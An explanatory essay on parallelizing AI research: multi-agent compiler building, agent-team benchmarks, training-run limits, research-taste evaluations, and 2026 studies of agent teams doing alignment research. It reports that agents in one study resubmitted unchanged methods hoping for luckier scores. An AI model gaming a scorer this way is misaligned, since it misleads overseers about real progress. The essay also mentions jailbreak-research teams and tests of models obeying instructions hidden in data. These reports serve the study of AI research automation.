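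While the project's members were finishing their paper, James Maynard, working alone, announced a bound of 600. He had returned to an idea from several months earlier, and his method didn't need the new distribution estimates, which were the hardest part of both Zhang's work and the project's. Tao had independently begun to reach similar conclusions. Maynard then joined the project, and together they reached 246. The group had improved Zhang's bound about 15,000-fold by dividing up his argument, but Maynard's simpler argument came from rethinking the method.

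The need to check proofs was another limit. Emmanuel Kowalski, who read the whole Polymath8 paper line by line, warned that a long paper by loosely organized authors could contain serious errors if nobody like Tao guided the work. Tao later started using Lean partly to remove this limit. In 2023, he divided a recent proof into lemmas of about five lines each, and volunteers helped him formalize it in about three weeks.

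His next project, Equational Theories, began in September 2024 to determine which of 4,694 algebraic laws imply which others, a total of 22 million separate questions. Volunteers settled more than 99% of them within days, mostly with simple programs, but a complete answer had to wait for the slowest. After a month, 238 questions remained. About 30 were left at the new year, and at the end of March the group had been stuck on the last four for weeks. Hartnett notes that many volunteers had drifted away by then, so the delay doesn't only reflect how hard those questions were.

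### A reference for testing each part

A C compiler translates programs written in C into instructions for a processor. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, published by the Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini in February 2026, describes how 16 Claude agents wrote one from scratch. They produced 100,000 lines of code in two weeks, at a cost of just under $20,000.

At first the work split easily because the compiler failed many separate tests. Each agent picked a different failing test and claimed it by adding a small file to a shared folder. Once the compiler passed 99% of the tests, each agent tried to get it to compile a different small open-source program.

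The agents stalled when they had to build the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, because it was one large task. Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes, so having 16 of them didn't help.

Carlini used GCC, an established C compiler, to separate the agents' work. A new test program compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the agents' compiler. If the kernel worked, the fault wasn't in the files the agents' compiler had handled. If it didn't, an agent could switch some of those files back to GCC and try again until it found the faulty one. Agents could then fix different bugs in different files.

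Suppose 20 of 1,000 files expose a bug. If the new compiler handles all 1,000, the build always fails, and every agent may see the same bug first. A random set of 50 files contains one of the 20 on average. If it contains exactly one, an agent can find that file in about six tests by repeatedly halving the set.

This method works less well when a fault involves more than one part. Some pairs of kernel files worked separately but failed together, and the agents needed another technique to find these pairs. If the new compiler handles a random 5% of the files, it handles a particular file one time in 20, but both files in a particular pair only about one time in 400.

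GCC was also a complete solution to the problem the agents were working on, but most open research problems have no such reference. Carlini explains how he removed an obstacle, but he doesn't say how long one agent would have taken, so his account doesn't include a speed-up.

GCC was already available, but Carlini had to think of using it this way. Willison (2026) draws a related lesson, that design matters more when AI automates the writing of code, from a review of the compiler's code by Chris Lattner, who has built several widely used compilers and languages. Near the end of the project, new features and fixes often broke parts of the compiler that had worked, so the parts were still not fully separate.

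### Faster tests

A simulator or small-scale proxy can make each step of serial work much shorter, though the steps still happen in the same order. Suppose an engineer improves a wing in ten rounds, and each round needs a month in a wind tunnel. If a simulation takes an hour, the ten rounds take ten hours of testing, plus a month in the tunnel to confirm the final design. A hundred engineers can also run the simulator at the same time, whereas they would have to queue for a single wind tunnel.

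Carlini gave his agents a proxy of this kind, an option to run a random 1% or 10% of the compiler's tests. The sample differed between agents but stayed the same each time an agent ran it, so the agent could see whether a change had broken something that used to work. If 16 agents each run a random 10%, a given test has an 81% chance of being run by at least one of them, while each agent waits for only a tenth of the tests.

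Proxies can mislead because they leave something out. If the simulator omits a kind of turbulence that matters for the new wing, a thousand simulated designs may all fail in the wind tunnel. A larger search can make this worse by finding designs that do well only because of the simulator's errors. Researchers also need to understand a system fairly well before they can simulate it. Kepler couldn't have replaced Brahe's decades of observations with simulated planets, because he would first have needed the laws he was looking for.

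### Trying every branch

Suppose an engineer has to make five successive choices with three options each, and the best option at each step depends on the earlier choices. Testing the three options for one choice before moving on to the next takes 3 × 5 = 15 tests over five rounds. Testing every complete sequence in parallel takes one round but 3⁵ = 243 tests. If testing a whole sequence takes no longer than testing one option, the parallel approach finishes five times as fast but needs about 16 times as many tests.

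There are also compromises, in which the engineer settles two or three choices per round:

| Choices settled in each round | Rounds | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 5 | 15 |
| 2, 2, 1 | 3 | 21 |
| 3, 2 | 2 | 36 |
| 5 | 1 | 243 |

Looking two choices ahead saves two rounds here and takes only six extra tests. Looking further ahead soon becomes impractical, because settling ten choices in one round takes 59,049 tests and settling 20 takes about 3.5 billion. To settle twice as many choices per round, the engineer has to square the number of machines.

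Better judgement reduces the testing needed much more than extra machines do. If the engineer can rule out one option for each choice, five choices need only 32 tests in one round. If the choices don't affect each other, all 15 original tests can run at once, because the best option for each choice doesn't depend on the others.

The method also requires the engineer to list the options in advance. In research, the result of one experiment often suggests what to try next, so some options aren't known until earlier experiments finish.

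### Teams of agents on different tasks

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested how much the structure of a task matters. They compared a single AI agent with four kinds of team on six benchmarks, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, for a total of 260 combinations. In one kind of team, the agents worked separately and the software combined their outputs. In the others, they reported to a coordinator, talked to each other or did both. The single agent and each team had the same tools and total computing budget.

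| Task | Success rate, one agent | Success rate, best kind of team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | 34.7% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 51.1% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% |

Financial analysis is easy to split among several agents. One agent can read regulatory news while another studies company filings and a third looks at operations, and a coordinator can then combine their findings. A single agent had to do these tasks one after another and often didn't get far enough with any of them.

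Crafting an object in the video game Minecraft takes a few steps in a fixed order. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A coordinated team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory. The recipe took one step to find and every agent could already see the inventory, so only the third agent did anything useful. All four kinds of team had success rates 39% to 70% lower, in relative terms, than the single agent.

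Some of this loss came from the fixed total budget, which gave each agent in a team fewer steps than the single agent had. That is a serious handicap when one agent has to carry out a whole sequence. The agents that worked separately did worst, with a success rate of 17%. This result is weak evidence about independent attempts with a good verifier, because the software combined the agents' outputs without picking the best one.

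Kim and colleagues also measured success, not elapsed time, so a team with no higher success rate may still have finished sooner. Two of the benchmarks used only 20 tasks for each combination, and newer models may coordinate better. Even so, finance and Minecraft had almost the same score on a measure of complexity, so difficulty alone doesn't explain why teams helped so much in finance and did so badly in Minecraft.

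### Brooks's law and identical copies

Brooks's law, from *The Mythical Man-Month*, is that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Newcomers take time to train, everyone has more colleagues to talk to, and some tasks can't be divided.

Suppose each worker spends 1% of their time communicating with each colleague. Fifty workers then spend about half their time communicating and do the work of about 25. A hundred workers spend 99% of their time communicating and do the work of one. If communication takes a tenth of the time, the best team size rises from about 50 to about 500, but a team of 1,000 again does the work of one. Faster communication allows a larger team, but its size is still limited if everyone has to talk to everyone else.

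AI copies avoid some of this overhead because they can start with the same context, but reading an earlier copy's logs takes time too. Carlini's agents began each of nearly 2,000 sessions with no memory of earlier ones and spent a significant part of the session learning the state of the project. Identical weights can also make coordination necessary. The agents usually chose the "next most obvious" problem, so without a way to claim tasks, several could easily have chosen the same one.

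The teams that Kim and colleagues tested needed between 1.6 and 6.2 times as many tokens as a single agent for the same performance. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that tokens per agent were lowest when about eight agents built a web application. Beyond that, doubling the number of agents more than doubled the total tokens. Both results show that AI agents use many tokens to coordinate, but neither shows that adding agents makes a project finish later, which is what Brooks claimed about people.

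With a shared log, workers don't have to repeat themselves, but they still have to read what others write. *More on the Polymath project* (Open Access News, 2009) excerpts an article in which Gowers and Nielsen describe the project's blogs and wiki as a collective short-term working memory. Polymath8's discussion reached about 50 comments a day, and Kowalski wrote that he often finds it difficult to follow such discussions closely for more than a few days. If 1,000 AI agents each add 1,000 tokens a day to a log, an agent that reads everything must read a million tokens a day, and the total reading still grows with the square of the number of agents.

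Exact interfaces reduce this cost, as they did in the Fermat run, because each worker needs to read only about the parts they use.

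## Machine learning research, activity by activity

A machine learning researcher may start fifty experiments in a day and spend the rest of the week working out what one of them means. Extra workers would help a lot with running experiments but much less with interpreting the results. How much a larger workforce would speed up AI research therefore depends on which activities take up most of researchers' time.

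David Owen of Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI, interviewed eight researchers about their daily work. *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) describes a cycle in which they form a hypothesis, design an experiment, run it, analyse the results and start again. This cycle can contain smaller ones. A researcher testing a new model design may get a strange result and have to form and test hypotheses about its cause before returning to the original question.

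The following list keeps most of the activities that Owen's interviewees described and adds tuning, ablations, evaluations and theory:

- Choosing directions: deciding which problems are worth working on.
- Generating hypotheses: proposing changes that might improve a model, or explanations for something it does.
- Designing experiments: deciding what to train or measure to test a hypothesis.
- Writing code: turning a planned experiment into a working program.
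- Debugging: finding and fixing mistakes in the code.
- Tuning: searching for good settings, such as the learning rate.
- Optimizing low-level code: making the routines that run on the chips faster, or able to work with less memory.
- Running ablations: removing one component of a method at a time to see how much each contributes.
- Making large training runs: training a full-size model and keeping the hardware working while it trains.
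- Building evaluations: writing tests of what a model can do or how it behaves.
- Interpreting results: deciding what the outcome of an experiment means.
- Developing theory: finding concepts or mathematics that explain why methods work or how AI systems will behave.

The table applies the five questions about splitting a problem to each activity.

| Activity | One success enough? | Luck in how long it takes | Do attempts differ? | Cheap to check? | Shortest successful attempt | What suits it |
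|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing directions | Often | Large | Less than they should | No, can take years | Months or years | One sustained line |
| Generating hypotheses | Yes | Large | Many duplicates | Only by experiment | Minutes | Independent attempts, if tests are cheap |
| Designing experiments | Yes | Moderate | Yes | After running them | Hours | Rounds that build on each other |
| Writing code | No | Small | Matters little | Mostly, with tests | Minutes to days | Division into parts |
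| Debugging | For one bug, yes | Large for deep bugs | Yes | Usually | Minutes to weeks | Depends on the bugs |
| Tuning | Yes | Large | Yes, if random | Yes, for small models | One training run | Independent attempts |
| Optimizing low-level code | Yes, for each routine | Large | Yes | Yes | Minutes to days | Independent attempts and division |
| Running ablations | No | Small | By design | Yes, with repeats | One training run | Division into parts |
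| Making large training runs | Yes | Small | Little | Partly | Weeks to months | One run, shared by many machines |
| Building evaluations | No | Small | Yes | Hard to tell if a test measures the right thing | Days to months | Division into parts |
| Interpreting results | Yes | Moderate | Somewhat | Often needs another experiment | Minutes to days | Rounds that build on each other |
| Developing theory | Yes | Large | Less than they should | Proofs yes, concepts no | Months or years | One sustained line |

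These entries are judgements, because nobody has measured how much extra workers speed up most of these activities. Tuning is the main exception. In the hyperparameter searches with ASHA, for example, 25 workers found a good setting 10 to 25 times as fast as one worker did.

Some activities also need many more runs, or become harder to split, as their scope grows. An ablation of ten components takes ten runs plus one with everything included, and all eleven can run at once. If the components affect each other, a researcher may want to test every combination, which takes 1,024 runs. In low-level code, many workers can each try to speed up a different routine and check the result by timing it. But one of Owen's interviewees described a harder task, designing a common structure that suits both the hardware and most of what deep learning researchers want to do. Every routine then depends on that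 design.

### Many small bugs or one deep one

If a program has 20 separate bugs, 20 workers can fix one each and finish in about the time the hardest bug takes.

A single bug can be much harder to split, especially if it doesn't cause a crash. *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) quotes a researcher who sometimes gets mathematically wrong results although the code reports no error. Suppose such a bug has 256 possible causes, and a six-hour training run can show whether the real one is in any chosen group. With one machine, a worker can halve the list with each run and find the cause after eight runs, or 48 hours. With eight machines, the worker can give each cause an eight-digit binary number and have each machine test the group with a 1 in a different digit, which identifies the cause in six hours.

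Checking possible causes of a bug in parallel only works if the real cause is on the list, and working out what to list is often the hard part. One bug can also hide another. An interviewee expected to need about five rounds of debugging for UL2, a fairly complex training method. If a bug appears only after the fourth round, nobody can fix it earlier by running the rounds in parallel.

Current models can't find some of these bugs. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced people can complete in hours or days. Independent attempts could help with bugs that the model finds only occasionally, because a rerun can confirm a correct diagnosis.

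Dividing up the code can also leave researchers with a poorer understanding of it. One of the more sceptical interviewees said that writing the code for a new idea himself, and seeing every decision it involved, was part of what made good research possible. If twenty agents write the code instead, somebody may have to read all of it before they can explain an odd result.

### Architectures are quick to propose and slow to test

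A model's architecture is the arrangement of calculations that turns its input into its output. An AI system can propose hundreds of changes to an architecture in an hour, and coding agents can implement each change separately. Up to that point, the search for new architectures is ideal for parallel attempts, except that some of the proposed changes are duplicates.

Testing the ideas is much slower. Suppose a company has 1,000 ideas and training a full-size model with one of them uses one unit of computing. Testing all of them at full size would use 1,000 units. As in successive halving, the company could instead test every idea on a model that needs a hundredth as much computing, the best 30 on models that need a tenth as much, and the best three at full size. That uses 10 + 3 + 3 = 16 units, but the rounds have to run one after another, and the last takes as long as a full training run.

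A failed test may also be misleading. One of Owen's interviewees asked what a researcher should conclude if an agent implements a method and reports that it doesn't work, since the method may be bad or the agent may have made a mistake. If agents botch one implementation in ten, a company that tries each idea once will wrongly reject about a tenth of its good ideas for this reason alone. Implementing each idea twice would reduce this to 1%, but only if the mistakes were independent.

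Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports on a separate set of interviews, held in March 2024, with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. Interviewers asked them to imagine replacing each employee with 30 AI copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. They estimated, with great uncertainty, that this 900-fold increase in thinking would make progress only about 2 to 20 times as fast. Most of them named the time that experiments take to run as the main limit, and one said that experiments were already waiting in a queue for computing power.

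Research could speed up much less than the thinking behind it, because training runs still take time. Suppose a project takes ten rounds, each with six hours of thinking and coding followed by a 20-hour training run, for a total of 260 hours. If AI researchers do the six hours of work 30 times as fast, each round still takes 20.2 hours, so the whole project is only 1.3 times as fast. To gain more, they would have to run several useful experiments in each round, shorten the experiments or need fewer rounds.

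### Interpretability and alignment theory

Interpretability researchers study the calculations inside trained models. Much of this work can be divided, because a large model has a huge number of internal parts and different workers can examine different ones. Researchers can often check a finding too. If they think a part detects insults, they can alter it and see whether the model treats insults differently.

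Deciding which parts of a model to examine is much harder than describing them. If researchers have divided the model into the wrong units, a million correct descriptions of those units may not explain how it reaches a decision. Finding better units is a conceptual problem, and it is unclear whether more descriptions would help.

Alignment research is also mixed. Some of its problems have a score, so they suit many parallel attempts. Chan and colleagues cite a case in which autonomous AI systems found better solutions to one AI safety research problem than human experts did. But a theory of what makes a highly capable AI system safe has no such score. Soares argues that developing that theory takes long stretches of serial work. Nobody has measured this, so the table's entry for theory is one of the least certain.

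### Why more machines don't always shorten a training run

To train a model, a computer takes a batch of examples and calculates how to change each of the model's weights to reduce its errors on them. It then changes all the weights slightly and repeats with a new batch. Each update starts from the weights that the previous one produced, so the updates have to be done in order.

Many machines can share the work of one training update by each processing part of the batch. Averaging over a larger batch gives a more accurate direction for the update, so training needs fewer updates. But the best direction changes as the weights change, so even a perfectly accurate update can only move them a limited distance. Once the direction is accurate enough, adding more examples to the batch mostly repeats work.

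Sam McCandlish, Jared Kaplan and colleagues described this trade-off in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (2018), when they were at OpenAI. Let B be the batch size and C the critical batch size. In their model,

updates needed = smallest possible number × (1 + C/B)

examples needed = smallest possible number × (1 + B/C).

At the critical batch size, training takes twice the smallest possible number of updates and twice the smallest possible number of examples.

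| Batch size, compared with the critical size | Updates, compared with the minimum | Examples, compared with the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 11 | 1.1 |
| Equal | 2 | 2 |
| 10 times | 1.1 | 11 |
| 100 times | 1.01 | 101 |

If the number of machines grows in proportion to the batch size, each update takes about the same time. Going from a tenth of the critical batch size to the critical size therefore takes ten times as many machines and makes training 5.5 times as fast. Another tenfold increase in batch size makes training only 1.8 times as fast again, and no batch size can make it more than twice as fast as it is at the critical size. The formula for the number of updates has the same form as the one for independent attempts with a minimum time.

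McCandlish and colleagues found that the critical batch size differed greatly between tasks and grew during training as the model made fewer errors. Later measurements by Zhang, Morwani and colleagues, in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?* (2024), suggest that for language models it depends mainly on the amount of training data and much less on model size. Developers who train on more data can therefore use more machines efficiently. But if the critical batch size grows more slowly than the data, the number of updates still rises. For example, if it grew as the square root of the data, four times as much data would take twice as many updates. The models in that study had at most about a billion parameters, so the results may not hold for today's largest models.

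Machines can also split the calculations within an update, with each handling part of the model. Adding machines helps until they spend more time sending each other results than they save by splitting the work.

Suppose a developer trains a model on 30 trillion tokens in batches of ten million. That takes three million updates, and at 2.6 seconds each, the run lasts about 90 days. This length is realistic, since Chan and colleagues put the longest current runs at three months or more.

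Developers publish few exact durations for training runs. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research. Its November 2026 report says that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models in July, August–September and September–October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* If each run took three months, some must have overlapped, but the dates don't show how long the runs took or whether they overlapped.

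Overlapping runs let a company release models more often, but a model still can't benefit from lessons learned too late in another model's training. Developers can avoid some of the wait by training an existing model further instead of starting a new one. More efficient training would also let them reach a given level of ability sooner. Chan and colleagues consider both possible but say it isn't clear how far either can go.

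### Small experiments and what they predict

A company that can afford one full-size training run can usually afford thousands of small ones, so researchers can run many at once. Small runs also finish sooner, so researchers learn from each round quickly. Forethought's interviewees said that the main limit on small experiments was often the time needed to write the code. If AI systems do the coding, researchers can run many more small experiments.

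According to the same interviews, researchers lose little time to bugs in large experiments because they usually try each experiment at a smaller scale first and catch mistakes there.

It is less clear whether a small run shows which method will be best for a large model. Suppose method A has an error rate of 10% on a small model and method B has 12%. Each tenfold increase in computing reduces A's error rate by a tenth and B's by a fifth:

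| Computing, compared with the small run | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 12.0% |
| 10 | 9.0% | 9.6% |
| 100 | 8.1% | 7.7% |
| 1,000 | 7.3% | 6.1% |

A company that tested only small models would choose A, and repeating the test a thousand times would make it more certain of the wrong answer. If it tested each method at two sizes, it would see that B improves faster and could work out that B should overtake A before computing increases 100-fold.

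This kind of forecast fails if a method starts to work only above a certain model size. One of Forethought's interviewees suggested that training on human ratings, which works for GPT-3 and GPT-4, might not improve the much smaller GPT-1 or GPT-2. One of Owen's interviewees said that frontier research includes training methods that never worked on small models but now work on large ones. Small experiments would have ruled these methods out, no matter how many researchers ran them.

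Both examples come from interviews, not controlled comparisons, and Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed. Researchers can already predict some results from very small models, and better prediction methods may extend the range of results they can predict. But small experiments may also become less informative about the largest models as those models grow. A company can benefit from small experiments even if their predictions are imperfect, but they need to rank methods well enough that the best ones usually reach the next round.

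### Choosing better experiments

A researcher who chooses better experiments needs fewer of them. This can reduce the number of rounds, which saves time even on work that more machines can't speed up.

People in the field often call this skill research taste. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) measured part of it on eight AI research tasks, including choosing training data and training language models. On each task, an AI model or a human expert proposed experiments one at a time. A separate AI agent, Claude Opus 4.8, wrote the code and reported the results, to reduce the effect of differences in coding ability. Each run had up to 40 hours of computing on one H100, an Nvidia AI chip, and up to 120 hours in total.

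Jaffe and Sherburn compared how much computing each model and the best human expert needed to reach the same score. A model that reaches the expert's 40-hour result in 20 hours has a multiplier of 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had an average multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), equivalent to matching the expert's 40-hour result in about 17 hours (9 to 35).

The scoring put the models at a disadvantage, because the experts' figure came from the best of at least two attempts at each task, while the models' figure was an average over six. But the test may overstate how well the models would do at an AI company, because its tasks had quick, reliable scores, which Jaffe and Sherburn note are rare in frontier research. When they hid the scoring method on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop could be due to chance,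 and the human experts hadn't attempted the harder version.

The multiplier covers work done in sequence, since each researcher ran one experiment at a time on one chip. Jaffe and Sherburn point out that extra machines let a researcher run more experiments in each round but don't add rounds in which to learn from results, as extra time does. Their main results therefore don't show how much a model would gain from ten chips at once. They think models' advantage in using parallel computing is probably growing faster than the advantage they measured, but they didn't test this.

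In one comparison, starting more training runs didn't help. When Claude Opus 4.8 designed the experiments and also wrote the code, it did about three times as many training runs as when a separate copy wrote the code, with the same amount of computing. Its multiplier was almost the same, at 0.80 compared with 0.84. Some of the extra runs must have been shorter, and the uncertainty is large, so this is weak evidence that the choice of runs matters more than the number.

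Thinking while an experiment runs may help more, because it adds no waiting time. Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 keep thinking until it had written 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. It became 1.38 times as efficient with its computing, but the confidence interval, from 0.86 to 2.18, includes 1, which would mean no improvement. The model often predicted the results and decided what would make it stop a run early.

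A researcher who could reliably predict results could skip some experiments, or start the next one before the last had finished. In one test, models predicted the scores of 1,173 experiments from the results of earlier ones. The best models closed about half of the gap between the accuracy of simply guessing the previous score and the best accuracy that random variation between runs allows. They would still need to run many of the experiments.

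The models also made mistakes that the best human experts avoided. In their first experiment, those experts measured how much scores varied between identical runs, and they later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a difference was due to luck. This mistake does more harm as the number of experiments grows.

The team classified the models' 540 official submissions and about 1,600 experiments from the most successful runs, and found no component that was new to the research literature. It found none in the human experts' submissions either, so the result doesn't show that the models are less inventive than people. The tasks may reward careful combinations of known methods so well that nobody had much reason to try something new.

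TasteVal also leaves out the choice of which problem to work on, which may matter more than any single experiment. Six of Owen's eight interviewees stressed planning and hypotheses, and one warned that a project on an unimportant topic can't recover. In company data, models have become better at choosing the next step within a project. gentic.news, summarizing Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, reports that the best model's suggestion beat the human choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. But METR's report concludes that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, according to a statement by McCandlish, now at Anthropic, in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

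### Where the time and computing go

Owen's interviewees said that coming up with hypotheses took little time compared with coding and debugging. Only a few gave numbers. One said that an AI system able to carry out well-defined experiments would automate 60% of their time, but another thought it would save hours or days in a project lasting several months. A third estimated that debugging took about 70% of their coding time.

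These interviews took place before AI systems wrote most of the code at leading companies, so the shares have probably changed a lot. If coding now takes much less time, researchers will spend a larger share of each project planning, waiting for experiments and interpreting them. Most of these activities are harder to split.

Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) divides the work much more finely, into more than 60 tasks, and rates how far AI has automated each, from 0 (not used) to 5 (autonomous). At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4, it does most of the task after a general request, while a person supervises and approves the result. Epoch AI calls its ratings quite subjective, and they don't measure how long each task takes.

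Anthropic used this scale for its R&D Automation Index, which it published in September 2026 and based on internal records, including Slack messages. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August (level 4), up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

The index relies on Claude models to rate work that Claude helped to do, so it could share their blind spots. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work, and that companies have no standard way to measure this. Even if the ratings are right, they measure who does the work, not whether it can be split into parallel parts. Claude could be leading a long chain of experiments that must run in order,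 or a thousand small coding tasks that could all run at once.

Anthropic also said that about 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time in August on its most-used internal platform for research and engineering. The company can therefore find separate work for a very large number of agents, but the figure doesn't show how many were writing code, waiting for experiments or repeating work that another agent had already done.

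There is even less information about computing. In one week in July, about 6% of the computing that Anthropic used for AI research and development went to safety work, or about 12% of the part used for AI-driven research. These estimates, which the company calls conservative, don't separate large training runs from small experiments, or either from the computing that runs the AI systems doing research. Chan and colleagues want policymakers to consider requiring companies to report how they divide their research spending between staff, experiments and AI labour.

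## What happens when many AI agents work on one research problem

In 2026, several groups each put teams of AI agents on a single research problem and measured their progress. Most chose problems whose solutions can be scored automatically, which are easier to work on in parallel than most research.

### Five agents for each of ten failures

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents retrain small language models to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each behaviour for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one H200 chip, had a separate program score it and posted the result on a forum all five could read.

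The score combined three to five public tests of the behaviour, and a method that failed to improve any one of them scored zero. The program also rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

Scores rose on all ten failures. The best methods also worked on a test that the agents never saw and on models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 experienced researchers spent up to eight hours on each of 30 ideas, covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

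The comparison favours the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers never saw a result and couldn't revise their ideas. Each agent team's figure is also the best of about 150 scored methods, so it includes some luck. In 26 of 1,601 cases, agents resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score.

The agents also needed a score that covered more than one test. One team optimized for a single test of whether a model obeys instructions hidden in the data it reads. Its best method closed 71% of the gap to a perfect score on that test. Of two related tests, the method closed 2% of the gap on one and widened the gap by 12% on the other.

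### Whether different starting points help

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an earlier Anthropic study, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 the problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. A method scores 0 if the strong model is no better than the weak one, and 1 if it does as well as it would with correct labels. Two of the researchers had reached 0.23 after a week of tuning known methods. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000. That score may be too high, because the agents could submit as often as they liked and learn from the results.

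Wen and colleagues compared two teams of nine AI agents. In one team, each agent started with a different, loosely described research direction. In the other, the agents chose their own directions and soon converged on a few approaches. The team with assigned directions improved faster and finished with a higher score.

Chen and colleagues found no such benefit in a test with more repetitions. They had 21 teams work on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training. Seven teams received no human idea, seven received one idea for all five agents, and seven received five different ideas. The teams given no idea finished slightly ahead, but the differences were within the uncertainty.

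Teams that started with five different ideas tried more varied methods at first. By a standard measure of diversity, their methods were as varied as an even spread over 3.7 types, compared with 2.8 for teams that shared one idea. The difference disappeared within about 20 methods, and in the second half of the runs, all the teams had the equivalent of about 1.3 types.

The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Wen and colleagues had only one team in each condition, so their result could be luck. They also found in early trials that specific ideas prepared in advance worked much worse than loose directions, and Chen and colleagues gave their teams specific ideas.

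The evidence that agents converge is stronger. On sycophancy, 98% of the proposed methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. In *Athanor* (2026), four agents spent 104 hours turning a basic language model into a general assistant. All four had built on the same public dataset within the first hour.

Convergence isn't always a mistake. When the *Athanor* agents later tried alternatives, these scored lower. But a team that has settled on one approach can't tell what it missed. When Chen and colleagues accepted only proposals that an AI judge found surprising, the agents scored as well as before on one failure and better on another. In a separate test of behaviour, the new method was much safer on power seeking but worse on sycophancy.

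### Thousands of trials on a small model

NanoGPT is a small program for training a language model, and people compete to make it train faster. *Prime Agent* (2026) describes a version of this "speedrun" in which the aim is to train a 124-million-parameter model to a fixed error level in as few steps as possible. Each record is an average over eight runs, to reduce the effect of luck.

*Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), by the AI company Prime Intellect, describes a two-week attempt in which two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, made about 10,000 training runs using about 14,000 H200 hours. Claude Code got down to 2,930 steps, 2% below the human baseline of 2,990. Codex reached 2,950, according to the company's *Autonomous Speedrunning Experiment*.

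Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* reports 153 later runs with 18 models. The best result came from Claude Fable 5, which started from a baseline of 3,290 steps. It saved 280 steps in the first 24 hours and another 284 over the next 7.7 days, or about 37 a day. That brought it to 2,726 steps, compared with the human record of 2,600. Progress slowed because the remaining improvements were harder to find, so the slowdown isn't evidence of how well agents work in parallel.

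In Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch, an agent repeatedly edits a small model's training code and keeps the changes that lower the model's error. *AutoScientists* (2026) compared a single agent working this way with three teams, which concentrated on the model's architecture, training schedule and optimizer. The teams reached the same error after 34 experiments, compared with 65 for the single agent.

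Running experiments in parallel saves time but doesn't by itself reduce the number needed, so the teams must have chosen better experiments or been luckier. The starting point also mattered a lot. When the single agent started with code that the teams had already improved over 50 experiments, it found no further improvement in 100 more experiments.

Gains on small models may not carry over to large ones. Wen and colleagues tried one of their agents' best methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the result by half a point, which was within the noise, though they suspect they could have adapted the method better. The methods for reducing bad behaviour carried over, but only to models a few times larger.

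### Sharing results during the work

Agents that read each other's results aren't making independent attempts. *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) measured what sharing adds by comparing teams of agents with the same number of agents working alone. The agents played ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games in which players must work out the rules over several levels. They ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, an older model that rarely finishes a game.

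A team of five agents finished games in 8.0% of trials, compared with 2.2% for the best of five separate agents. Matching the team took 33 separate agents. On one game, a lone agent failed in all 64 trials, but teams of five finished it in 65% of theirs.

Sharing helps so much because one agent's success at a stage lets the others move on to the next. Suppose a problem has five stages and each agent has a 50% chance of getting through each one. A lone agent finishes about 3% of the time. If five agents work separately, at least one finishes about 15% of the time. If they share every success, the team gets stuck only when all five fail at the same stage, so it finishes about 85% of the time.

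Teamwork helps only if agents can recognize partial success. On a set of command-line tasks with less reliable feedback, Park and colleagues found that a team of two did no better than two separate agents. Separate agents also did better on the games when each had fewer than about 400,000 tokens, because coordination used some of them. Chen and colleagues found that a team closed 23% of the gap on sycophancy with the forum and 17% without it, but they ran each version only once.

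### From one agent to a hundred

Wen and colleagues suggest that thousands of agents could in principle compress months of human research into hours, but they tested only nine. Trammell proposes an experiment to measure how the benefit changes with the number of agents. Researchers would give larger and larger groups of agents one well-defined problem, such as making NanoGPT train more efficiently, and measure their progress over a fixed period. This would show how many agents can work on the problem before extra ones start to duplicate work or get in each other's way, and whether better coordination tools raise that number.

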